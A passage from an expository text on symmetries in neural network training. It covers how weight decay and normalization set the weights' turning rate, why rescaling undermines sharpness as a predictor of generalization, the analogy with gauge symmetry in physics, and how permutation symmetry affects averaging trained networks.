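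Each gradient step is therefore at a right angle to the weights, and Pythagoras' theorem gives their new length. With learning rate η and gradient g,

|w_new|² = |w|² + η²|g|².

A gradient step with η = 1 from (3, 4) leads to about (3.154, 3.885), which raises the squared length of the weights from 25 to 25.037. Plain gradient steps lengthen the weights regardless of the data, but gradient flow would keep their length constant, by Kunin and colleagues' conservation law.

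Longer weights also turn more slowly. If G is the size of the gradient when the weights have length 1, the gradient at length |w| is G/|w|, and one step turns the weights by an angle of about ηG/|w|². Van Laarhoven calls η/|w|² the effective learning rate. At (6, 8) it is a quarter of its value at (3, 4), although the network computes the same function at both.

Training therefore lowers its own effective learning rate. This can be useful, since engineers often lower the learning rate on purpose. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) proves that, with this automatic slowing, the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. But the slowing is hard to control, and the effective rate can fall too far if nothing counteracts it.

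### The changed role of weight decay

Weight decay opposes this growth. Engineers adopted it to prevent overfitting, on the theory that smaller weights produce simpler functions. But when a layer is followed by normalization, scaling down its weights doesn't change the function, so weight decay can't help in that way. Van Laarhoven concluded that it helps by keeping the weights small, which keeps the effective learning rate high.

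*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports the effective learning rate for the first layer of ResNet32, an image-recognition network. Without weight decay, it fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data. With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant between scheduled changes in the learning rate. The paper attributes nearly all of weight decay's benefit on new data to this difference.

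We can calculate where growth and decay balance. With weight decay of strength λ, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and subtracts ηg.

1. The new squared length is (1 − ηλ)²|w|² + η²G²/|w|².
2. When ηλ is small, decay removes about 2ηλ|w|², and the gradient step adds η²G²/|w|².
3. These amounts are equal when |w|⁴ = (η/2λ)·G².
4. At that length, the angle ηG/|w|² equals √(2ηλ) radians per step.

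The last formula does not contain the size of the gradient, so the engineer's two settings determine how fast the weights turn. For example, with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0001, the weights settle at a length of about 5.6 if G = 1 and about 1.8 if G = 0.1, but in both cases they then turn by 0.0063 radians, or 0.36 degrees, per step.

The balance is stable because weights that are too long lose more length to decay and gain less from the gradient. A small deviation shrinks by about 63% in 1/(4ηλ) steps, which is 12,500 here. The balance requires steps of finite size, since under gradient flow decay would shrink the weights toward zero.

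*Spherical Motion Dynamics* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which plain stochastic gradient descent reaches this balance. The loss must be exactly scale-invariant and ηλ must be small. The average of G² must also stay roughly constant while the length settles, and G² must not fall too far below that average. Wan and colleagues also pointed out that weights which keep turning by a fixed angle have not converged, contrary to van Laarhoven's assumption that training was already finished. The architecture guarantees the scale symmetry, but only experiments can show whether G² is steady enough.

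### Tests on image networks

Van Laarhoven trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled images, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Where training had time to settle, the length of the weights roughly followed the fourth root of η/λ. The best learning rate was inversely proportional to the weight decay, which keeps ηλ constant. (The paper gives the settled effective rate as √(η/λ), but its own formulas imply √(ηλ).)

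Li and Arora (2019) showed in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* that multiplying scale-invariant weights by a factor ρ < 1 has the same effect on later training as dividing the learning rate by ρ². An engineer can therefore replace weight decay with an exponentially increasing learning rate, and the network will compute the same function at every step. Without momentum, the settings in the example above require the rate to rise by only 0.004% per step, but after 100,000 steps it is about 55 times its starting value.

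Li and Arora tried this with momentum on PreResNet32, another image network. The learning rate grew by a factor of 1.481 with each pass through the data, which would multiply it by more than 300 million in 50 passes. Such a rate would ordinarily make training fail. The weights grew exponentially, as the proof implies, and a version adapted to the usual drops in the learning rate performed much like standard training. *Position* (2025) uses the same equivalence to criticize measures meant to indicate how well a network will do on new data, because a measure that depends on the size of the weights can grow enormously while the network's function stays the same.

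Wan and colleagues tested the predicted turning angle directly by training ResNet-50, a larger image network, on the ImageNet photographs with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0001. In the layer they tracked, the length and the angle agreed well with the theory. The predicted angle was 0.36 degrees per step without momentum and 0.26 degrees with a momentum coefficient of 0.9.

In ordinary training, engineers often divide the learning rate by 10 partway through. The length of the weights should then settle at a value smaller by a factor of 10^(1/4), or about 1.78, but decay needs many steps to shorten them, and until then they turn too slowly. In the ImageNet run, the angle reached its new predicted value within 15 passes after the first drop, but not after the later drops.

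Wan and colleagues then divided the weights by 1.78 at each drop. This didn't change what the network computed at that moment, but the angle now stayed close to its predicted value throughout. They got the same result with Mask R-CNN, a network that locates objects in pictures. By French and Saatsi's standard, this is good evidence that the speed of turning depends on the weights' length, since Wan and colleagues changed the length without changing the function.

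### Other optimizers

*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) derives the corresponding angles for other optimizers, including AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. In the table, α and β₁ control how strongly past gradients influence a step.

| Training rule | Turn per step at balance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on random batches | √(2ηλ) | 0.36° for η = 0.2, λ = 0.0001 |
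| The same with momentum | √(2ηλ/(1 + α)) | 0.26° for the same settings and α = 0.9 |
| AdamW | √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) | 0.19° for η = 0.001, λ = 0.1, β₁ = 0.9 |

The AdamW prediction held very well in the scale-invariant layers of a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights. In older versions of Adam, weight decay passes through the same adjustment as the gradient, so the angle at balance depends on the gradient's size. When Kosson and colleagues trained an image network this way, some layers turned about 30 times as fast as others. With AdamW, the layers turned at similar speeds and the network scored about half a percentage point higher. The architecture had the same symmetry in both cases, so the difference came from the optimizer.

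Kosson and colleagues also removed weight decay, kept the length of the weights constant and set the average angle to the predicted value. On CIFAR-10, a small network reached 92.4% accuracy this way, compared with 92.2% for ordinary AdamW and 91.1% for AdamW without weight decay.

On a German-to-English translation task, the substitution at first lowered the score from 34.6 to 20.0. The original weight decay was so weak that the weights never reached balance during training, which made the predicted angle far too small. After some tuning, the score rose to 34.7.

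### Language models and fixed weight lengths

The same theory explains why the gradient often grows rapidly near the end of long language-model training runs, when one might expect training to settle. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, notes that at balance the ratio of gradient length to weight length is √(2λ/η). Engineers usually lower η toward zero at the end, which drives the ratio up.

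Defazio's remedy is to lower the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, so their ratio stays constant. In a language model with 120 million weights, this largely removed the late rise and lowered the loss. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) applies the same reasoning to training without a learning-rate schedule. There, the gradient more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 but was steadier with 0.002.

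Weight decay also matters when engineers tune a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) identifies weight decay whose strength doesn't depend on the learning rate as a central reason the reused rate works.

If weight decay mainly determines how long the weights are and therefore how fast they turn, an engineer could set both directly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Hyperball, an addition to existing optimizers that holds each weight matrix at its starting length and fixes the relative size of each update. Some architectures use a similar constraint. The transformer nGPT, for example, keeps the columns of its weight matrices at length 1. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026)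 shows that, for small steps, weight decay has almost no further effect once the length is fixed.

Wen and colleagues tested Hyperball on language models with up to 1.2 billion weights, using Muon, an optimizer that adjusts whole weight matrices at once. AdamW would have needed 20–30% more text to match Muon with Hyperball at the largest size, but only about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. They also compared two AdamW runs with the same ηλ, one with twice the learning rate and half the weight decay of the other. The loss curves nearly coincided, although the measured weights were about twice as long in the run with the higher learning rate.

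Runs with Hyperball typically start worse and finish better, which seems odd at first because fixing a quantity that doesn't affect the function should change nothing. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, suspected that the difference arose because real transformers were not symmetric enough. They modified a GPT-2-style model to make it exactly scale-invariant in its hidden weight matrices, but the difference persisted.

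They then adjusted the Hyperball run so that its weights turned by the same angle at each step as in the ordinary run, and rescaled the gradients that fed its momentum. The two loss curves became nearly identical. Adjusting the ordinary run to match the Hyperball run also worked. Fixing the length of the weights therefore matters because it changes how fast they turn.

Momentum complicates this account, because an average of past gradients isn't necessarily perpendicular to the current weights. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the part of each update that points along the weights and found that it had little direct effect on the angle. The paper attributes most of Hyperball's difference to how the effective step size changes over training.

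### A law with a limited domain

The derivation assumes a normalization layer, but removing that layer doesn't always change the weights' behavior much. ResNet-50's final layer has no normalization after it, so its gradient can have a component along the weights. Kosson and colleagues found that this component acts like a change in the weight decay, and that the layer's weights turned only somewhat more slowly than the formula predicts. The weights of an ordinary GPT-2, which isn't scale-invariant, also often turned by close to the predicted angle.

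The derivation for AdamW relies less on symmetry. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its steps may not be perpendicular to the weights even when the gradient is. Kosson and colleagues instead assume that noise dominates the updates, and random updates are perpendicular to the weights on average with or without a symmetry. The AdamW formula's success is therefore weaker evidence for the symmetry's role than the success of √(2ηλ) under plain gradient descent.

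Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar regularity in transformers that lack exact scale symmetry. These models add each block's output to an unnormalized copy of its input, so the size of the weights can affect the result. The team trained pairs of models with very different learning rates and weight lengths but the same ratio η/|w| at every step. (For optimizers like Adam, which already adjust for the size of the gradient, the effective rate is η/|w| instead of η/|w|².)

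In 26 such comparisons, the median difference between the loss curves was 0.0025, and none reached 0.005. In one of these set-ups, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data produced larger differences, of 0.011 and 0.016. The ratio also helped predict the loss in new cases. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss to four runs without Hyperball and applied it to two runs with Hyperball. The average error was 0.021 when the formula used the ratio, and 0.251 when it used the learning rate alone.

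Scale symmetry suggested which ratio to look at, but it does not fully explain why the ratio works so well, and Liu and colleagues don't yet know the mechanism. When they stopped the normalization layers' gains from changing during training, the model became closer to scale-invariant, yet the average mismatch rose from 0.0052 to 0.0184. The match also worsened when they varied the learning rate and weight length together very rapidly.

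A physical formula can have a limited domain too. The period of a pendulum, 2π√(ℓ/g), holds only for small swings, and it fails if we replace the rod with a spring. Nobody concludes that it merely describes pendulums built to obey it. The formula combines a design with a law of motion, just as √(2ηλ) combines a normalization layer with a training rule. In both cases, we can use a wider theory to predict what happens outside the domain. Large swings take longer by an amount we can calculate, and a gradient component along the weights acts like extra or reduced weight decay.

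In these respects the turning formula is the same kind of thing as a physical law about a particular sort of device. It differs from energy conservation, which physicists expect to hold even for forces they haven't discovered, because nobody should expect an optimizer that hasn't been invented to turn weights by √(2ηλ). The regularity that Liu and colleagues found resembles a physical law in another way, in that no proof sets its limits, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

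## Rescaling symmetry and the sharpness of minima

A network that fits its training examples may still do badly on new ones. Engineers would like to predict generalization, meaning how well a network does on new examples, from the trained weights alone. One popular predictor is the sharpness of the minimum where training ends, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from it. The best-known objection to using sharpness this way comes from rescaling symmetry.

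### Flat minima

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat region, where the weights can change somewhat without raising the loss much. They reasoned, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) recounts, that weights in a flat region need less precision and so take less information to describe, and that simpler descriptions are less likely to have fitted chance patterns in the data. Nitish Keskar and colleagues later found that training on smaller batches led to flatter minima and better generalization.

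Researchers have measured flatness in several ways. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber took it to mean the size of the connected region in which the loss stays low. Keskar's team looked for the highest loss within a small distance of the minimum. Others use the curvature of the loss, which comes from its second derivatives. Curvature usually varies with direction, so they report either the largest curvature or the sum over all directions.

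### One function at many sharpnesses

Take the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x again, and train it on the input 1 with target 1, so that

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum, and any two such pairs with positive weights are rescalings of each other. At each minimum, the curvature is zero along the rescaling direction, (w₁, −w₂), and w₁² + w₂² in the perpendicular direction. The largest curvature is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both pairs compute f(x) = x.

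Keskar's kind of measure has the same problem. If we move the weights by at most 0.1, the loss can rise to about 0.011 from (1, 1), but to 0.50 from (10, 0.1), where the step can double the output or reduce it to zero. Measuring flatness by the size of the low-loss region fails for a different reason, because the region extends without end along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Its area is infinite, so every minimum counts as infinitely flat.

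Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this happens in ReLU networks generally. Rescaling can raise the largest curvature at almost any minimum as high as we like without changing the function, and in deeper networks it can raise many of the curvatures at once. So for any flat minimum that generalizes well, there is a sharp one that generalizes exactly as well. They could not find a similar construction for one of Keskar's measures, which is based on the highest loss only within a randomly chosen set of directions.

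Rescaling can make the two-weight network's minimum as sharp as we like, but it cannot bring the largest curvature below 2, because w₁² + w₂² is never less than 2w₁w₂. For weights before a normalization layer, the curvature has no such floor, because multiplying the weights by c divides it by c². Rescaling can therefore make the minimum arbitrarily sharp or flat without changing the function.

Physicists have long used symmetry in this way to decide which quantities are real. Brading and Castellani describe the idea, common since the early twentieth century, that objective quantities are those that stay the same under the relevant transformations. In special relativity, for example, observers in relative motion disagree about the time and the distance between two events, but they agree on a combination of the two called the interval. By the same standard, the largest curvature is not a property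 of the function a ReLU network computes.

### Measures that rescaling cannot change

An obvious reply is to measure sharpness differently. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness, which moves each weight in proportion to its size, so a weight of 10 moves a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the two-weight network, this means multiplying each second derivative by the sizes of the two weights involved. The largest curvature is then 2 at every minimum, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

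For ReLU networks, we also know which symmetries such a measure has to respect. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that rescaling and reordering neurons, alone or together, are the only very smooth transformations of the whole weight space that always preserve the function. Particular weight settings can have further equivalents, as with the neuron that always outputs zero. Each hidden neuron's rescaling makes one weight redundant, so a network with S weights and H hidden neurons effectively has S − H adjustable numbers.

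But many different measures of sharpness are unaffected by rescaling, and the symmetry doesn't determine which to use. In the two-weight network, rescaling leaves only the product p = w₁w₂ unchanged. As a function of p, the loss has a curvature of 1 at its minimum whatever the target is. If we measure changes in p as proportions instead, the curvature is 1 for a target of 1 but 16 for a target of 4. Both measures are unaffected by rescaling, but the minimum for a target of 4 is sharper only under the second.

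The same choice comes up in more general theories. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness on the quotient space, where all the weight settings that a symmetry connects become a single point. The definition needs a measure of distance in that space, which Miyagawa has to supply separately. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) offers one option, which is to measure how far the network's outputs move on the training examples. This separates directions that are flat only because of a symmetry from directions in which the function really changes little.

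Dinh and colleagues had already made a related point that doesn't depend on symmetry. An engineer could store a smooth function of each weight instead of the weight itself, and a suitable function would make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp. They concluded that flatness means nothing until somebody specifies and justifies the coordinates.

### How well sharpness tracks generalization

The evidence is mixed on whether correcting for symmetry makes sharpness a good predictor of generalization, as it should if symmetry were the only problem. Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. They scored each measure by how well its ranking of the networks matched their ranking by generalization, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports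 that two measures combining sharpness with the size of the weights scored only 0.360 and 0.398, and that leaving out the size made little difference.

Cheng's team suspected that combining the two factors into one number had lost information. They instead looked for pairs of networks in which one was both less sharp and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network still had the larger gap between its loss on new data and on the training data. They tried four measures of sharpness with four of complexity, and suitable combinations worked well across many, though not all, architectures, datasets and training methods.

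All four of their sharpness measures were unaffected by rescaling, but those based on curvature at the minimum sometimes failed, while those based on larger movements of the weights often did much better. So being unaffected by rescaling isn't enough to make a measure informative.

A measure doesn't always need to be invariant under rescaling to be useful, either. The overall size of the weights changes under rescaling, yet it was a useful measure of complexity for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. A likely reason is that weight decay pushes each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights toward balance, as Deng and colleagues note. Networks trained in the same way then end up with comparable scales, and researchers don't arbitrarily rescale them before measuring. Dinh's argument shows that sharpness can't be what makes a function generalize, but sharpness may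 still be a decent indicator among networks with similar training.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect exceptions. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks and proved that in some settings the flattest networks must generalize. In other settings, some of the flattest networks fail to generalize, and so do algorithms that seek flat minima. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest networks fail to generalize, but the algorithms still find ones that do, which flatness alone can't explain.

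### Transformers and a larger symmetry

Sharpness has been the worst at predicting generalization in transformers. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that for GPT-2 models trained with AdamW, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap between training and test loss, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that adaptive sharpness gave inconsistent results in transformers too.

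da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, attribute this to a symmetry that adaptive sharpness ignores. Since an attention head's query and key matrices matter only through their product, we can mix their columns by any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the other matrix. Rescaling is only a special case.

The correction for rescaling can go wrong here by making the measure sensitive to rotation, as a small example shows. Let a query vector q and a key vector k each have two weights, and let the loss be ½(q·k − 1)². With q = k = (1, 0), the largest curvature is 2 by both the ordinary and the adaptive measure. Now rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, so that q = k ≈ (0.71, 0.71). Rotating two vectors together never changes their dot product, so it is still 1. The ordinary measure is still 2, but the adaptive one falls to 1 because it depends on how each vector's length is divided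 between its two weights.

Da Silva's team defined geodesic sharpness, a measure that stays the same under all of the mixings. It moves the weights along the shortest paths in the quotient space, which generally look curved in the original weight space. Straight-line approximations to these paths yield the existing adaptive measures. Geodesic sharpness correlated strongly with generalization in image and text transformers, where earlier measures had shown little correlation. This is good evidence that the symmetry was obscuring a pattern, although a correlation doesn't establish that flatness causes good generalization.

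### When identical networks report different uncertainty

Similar trouble arises in methods that estimate how confident a network should be. The Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution of plausible weights around the trained weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply and wide where it is flat. Another setting, the prior precision, sets how strongly we expect weights to be small before seeing any data. Engineers often use a score called the marginal likelihood to choose this setting and to choose between models. Rescaling changes the curvatures and the sizes of the weights, so it changes the score.

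In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, Pal and Rai (2026) made 20 rescaled copies of one network trained to recognize clothing. The copies computed the same function, but the chosen prior precision varied by a factor of about 4, and the copies' predicted probabilities after the Laplace correction differed by as much as 0.26. Rescaling could also reverse the method's choice between two models. A network 64 neurons wide scored better than one 128 wide when both had balanced weights. After Pal and Rai rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one mildly, the wider one scored better in all 400 comparisons.

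Their remedy is to rescale every network to a standard form before applying the method, for example by making each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equally large. This removed almost all the variation. It also helped an image network that had not been deliberately rescaled. That network was right 77% of the time, but without the remedy the method gave it an average confidence of only 53%. Rescaling it to the standard form raised this to 64%. In larger networks with normalization layers, training had already left the relevant weights nearly balanced, and the correction made little difference to the predictions.

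As with sharpness, the symmetry did not determine which remedy to use. Pal and Rai tried five standard forms, which divide the size differently between incoming and outgoing weights, and got somewhat different confidence estimates. They used the marginal likelihood to choose among the forms.

### Gauge symmetry in physics

Pal and Rai call their standard form a gauge, a term from physics. In *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, Wang and Wang (2026) likewise treat the mixing symmetries of attention heads as gauge symmetries.

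A battery's voltage is the difference between the electric potentials at its two ends, so adding 100 volts to the potential everywhere changes no currents or forces. Electromagnetism also lets us change the potentials by amounts that vary from place to place and from moment to moment, as long as we change the electric and magnetic potentials together in the right way and shift the phases of any electron waves to match. Such a change is called a local gauge transformation. Most physicists and philosophers think the descriptions before and after it represent the same physical state, and treat the freedom to make it as redundancy in the description.

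It is puzzling that anyone could observe a symmetry that only relates two descriptions of one state, yet Galileo described such an observation. No experiment inside a closed cabin reveals whether a ship is sailing smoothly or standing still. Peter Kosso argued in 2000 that observing a symmetry directly requires observing both that the transformation has taken place and that something has stayed the same. Someone on the shore can see that the ship is moving, and someone in the cabin can see that balls still drop straight down. Kosso concluded that symmetries like this one are directly observable, but that the evidence for local gauge symmetries is only indirect, through the laws that have them.

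Brading and Brown (2004), in *Are Gauge Symmetry Transformations Observable?*, accept the conclusion but reject part of Kosso's argument for it. Kosso discussed an experiment that splits an electron beam in two, shifts the phase of one half, and recombines the halves. The phase shift changes the pattern on the screen, and Kosso took the shift to be a gauge transformation of the electrons alone. Brading and Brown point out that a gauge transformation would shift both halves equally wherever they overlap, leaving the pattern unchanged. In their view, a local gauge transformation never makes a measurable difference, so nobody could observe one.

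Greaves and Wallace disagree in *Empirical consequences of symmetries* (2011). Moving the whole universe at a steady speed would make no observable difference either. The ship example is informative because only part of the world moves, and they think gauge symmetries can work the same way. Michael Faraday sat inside a metal-walled cube while it was charged, and none of his instruments detected the charge. Charging the cube raised the potential of everything inside, which is a gauge transformation of the interior, but someone outside could have measured the difference. They consider the split beam an even closer match to the ship example, with one half of the beam as the ship and the other as the shore.

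The continuing dispute is about whether a change to one part of a system can count as an instance of the gauge symmetry when the same change made everywhere would only redescribe the system. Friederich, in *Symmetries and the identity of physical states*, argues that the local gauge symmetries of particle physics have no direct observable significance. *Holism as the empirical significance of symmetries* defends a middle position, on which a limited set of gauge transformations has such significance under special conditions.

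### A test with a step size of 0.1

Rescaling a network leaves its output for every input unchanged, as a gauge symmetry would, but it is not redundant in the same sense once we consider training. In physics, two descriptions that differ by a gauge transformation stay equivalent as time passes. We have already seen that two rescaled copies of a network often compute different functions after further training, and with finite steps one copy may fail to train at all.

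For a learning rate of 0.1, the stability threshold calculated earlier is a curvature of 20. Each step multiplies a small error by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 at (1, 1), and by 1 − 0.1 × 100.01, or about −9, at (10, 0.1).

If one network starts at (1, 1.01) and the other at (10, 0.101), both compute 1.01x, which is 1% away from the target.

| Steps | Output from (1, 1.01) | Output from (10, 0.101) |
|---|---|---|
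| 0 | 1.010 | 1.010 |
| 1 | 1.008 | 0.910 |
| 2 | 1.006 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1.005 | −6.28 |
| 4 | 1.004 | 63.3 |

The first network approaches the target and the second diverges, so rescaling preserves the function but not the training process. In Kosso's terms, we can observe the transformation by reading the weights from memory, but the training that follows doesn't stay the same. Permutation symmetry passes Kosso's test because the training rule has the same symmetry. For the general case, *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) has to add an explicit assumption about the training steps before it can describe stochastic gradient descent in the quotient space.

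Which of the two copies does better depends on the engineer's settings. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold rises to 200 and both minima are stable. The sharper network now learns much faster because each step removes nearly all of its error, compared with only 2% for the other network.

An engineer can also restore the redundancy by switching to natural gradient descent, whereas physicists have no corresponding choice about electromagnetism. With a learning rate of 0.1, natural gradient descent reduces a small error by about 10% per step from either starting point.

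The test also shows that ordinary curvature, though a poor measure of the function, is the right measure for predicting whether gradient descent is stable. Adaptive sharpness is 2 at both minima, so we can't use it to predict that training will settle at one and move away from the other, but we can use ordinary curvature.

Stability can also limit which functions training finds. Suppose the target is a positive number y instead of 1. Among all the settings with w₁w₂ = y, the smallest possible value of the largest curvature is 2y. Rescaling the weights can't change this value, so it is a property of the function. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent therefore can't converge to any function steeper than 10x. A target of 12, for example, would need a curvature of at least 24, which is above the stability limit of 20.

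Miyagawa proves a more general result of this kind for an idealized version of stochastic gradient descent that moves in the quotient space. If a minimum that fits the data exactly is stable, the sum of its curvatures in that space is at most 2B/η, where B is the number of examples per batch and η is the learning rate. Under further assumptions, this limits how sharply the output can change with the input, and so how badly the network can do on new examples close to the training data. In a test on small ReLU networks, all 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size stayed within the limit. Dinh's objection doesn't apply to arguments of this form, because rescaling can't change curvature in the quotient space.

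## Permutation symmetry and the averaging of trained networks

If we train two networks of the same design on the same data from different random starting weights, both usually work well, but a network with the average of their weights usually works badly. A leading explanation is permutation symmetry. The order of the hidden neurons doesn't affect what a network computes, so two training runs can produce similar neurons in different orders, and averaging the weights combines neurons that have unrelated functions. Researchers have tested this explanation by building networks without the symmetry and averaging their weights.

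The question also matters in practice because, as *Model Merging* (2026) notes, a successful average gives some of the benefit of running several networks while requiring the computation of only one.

### Two networks that average to zero

Two networks each have one input, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. Network A has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1), so it computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. Network B has incoming weights (−1, 1) and outgoing weights (−1, 1), so it has the same two neurons in the opposite order and also computes x. Averaging the two networks' weights gives all zeros, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. If we swap B's neurons before averaging, B's weights become identical to A's, and the averaged network computes x.

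Researchers usually examine the whole straight line between two networks. A mixture of A and B in the proportions 1 − t and t computes (1 − 2t)²·x, so the output falls to 0.25x a quarter of the way along the line. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which a mixed network's loss exceeds the same mixture of A's and B's losses. With an input of 1, a target of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the barrier is 0.5 before the swap and 0 after it. Two networks with a barrier near zero have linear mode connectivity, a term that Jonathan Frankle and colleagues introduced in 2020.

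The symmetry explains the mismatch only if the random starting weights favor no order of the neurons and the training rule treats all neurons alike. Both are true of ordinary training, so every order is equally likely, and two runs that produced the same ten hidden neurons would almost never produce them in the same order.

Another premise is that separately trained networks find roughly the same neurons. This is an empirical premise, since the symmetry doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron and biases, and all its inputs lie between 0 and 1. It can compute x as relu(x) or as 1 − relu(1 − x). Averaging the parameters of these two solutions gives a network that outputs 0.5 for every input. Reordering can't fix this because there is only one hidden neuron, and rescaling can't fix it either.

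### The conjecture and its first tests

Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that such cases rarely arise in practice. *REPAIR* (2022) restates the conjecture: if a network is wide enough, with enough neurons in its layers, all the solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds for a task have no barrier between them once their neurons are suitably reordered. This claim is much stronger than anything the symmetry alone implies, and it could be false.

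*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the idea from a strong one. In the weak version, every pair of networks has some reordering that connects the two. In the strong version, each network has a single reordering that connects it to all the others at once, which would let us average many networks. The evidence at the time supported only the weak version.

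Entezari's team had little direct evidence. According to *Git Re-Basin* (2022), they demonstrated linear mode connectivity only for a network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In larger networks they had not found reorderings that would remove the barriers, so their results did not rule out barriers that no reordering could remove.

*Git Re-Basin* supplied methods for finding the reorderings. One, weight matching, looks for the order of B's neurons that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. An exact search is impractical in a deep network because the best order for one layer depends on the orders chosen for the neighboring layers. The method therefore reorders one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until no change brings the weights closer. Another method, activation matching, pairs neurons whose outputs rise and fall together on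 the same data. With these methods, *Git Re-Basin* reported the first zero barrier between separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. It also gave a counterexample to the idea that all solutions lie in a single basin.

Success depended on width and on the kind of normalization. ResNet-20 needed layers 32 times as wide as usual, and VGG-16 needed layers four times as wide. The ResNets with zero barriers used layer normalization, and *REPAIR* later extended the result to batch normalization.

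*REPAIR* identified one reason for the failures, called variance collapse. If the outputs of two matched neurons each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their average has variance 0.75. This reduction builds up from layer to layer, until neurons deep in the averaged network give nearly the same output for every input. *REPAIR* corrects this by rescaling the averaged network's neurons so that their outputs vary as much as in the original networks.

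There are also proofs for restricted cases. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) cites a proof that if reordering brings two networks close enough, they are linearly connected. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in certain linear networks, the perfect solutions fall into separate pieces that no continuous path joins, and that reordering can move a network from one piece to another. The paths within a piece may be curved, though, so this doesn't show that averaging would work.

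### Transformers need more than reordering

In transformers, reordering removes only part of the barrier. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also used a symmetry of the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each block of a transformer adds its output. The only nonlinear operation applied to the stream itself is normalization. Once the surrounding weights absorb some parts of that operation, it only divides the list by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change. We can therefore rotate the whole stream and compensate in those weights.

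The team trained small image transformers and small GPT-2-style language models from scratch and measured the barriers on test data.

| Method of alignment | Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

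Learned matching adjusts the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss of the mixed network. The last two rows use the same search method apart from rotation, so comparing them shows that rotation matters. But weight matching with rotations did about as well as learned reordering alone, so the quality of the search matters too. When a barrier remains, a symmetry transformation that would remove it may therefore exist but not have been found.

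### Very wide networks average well without reordering

*Model Merging* calls permutation symmetries "a primary obstacle to linear connectivity". But in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that as they widened their networks, plain averages became steadily more accurate and eventually nearly matched the original networks. Applying random reorderings before averaging did no harm either. If the symmetry were enough to cause the problem, widening the networks should have made the averages less accurate, because a wider layer has more possible orders.

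Averaging two ResNet-20s at 32 times the usual width lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 percentage points without reordering their units, and by 5.1 points after weight matching. For VGG-11 at 16 times the usual width, the drops were 1.3 and 7.0 points. These figures come from only three pairs of networks and vary considerably, so they don't establish that matching is harmful, but they show that very wide networks can be averaged without it.

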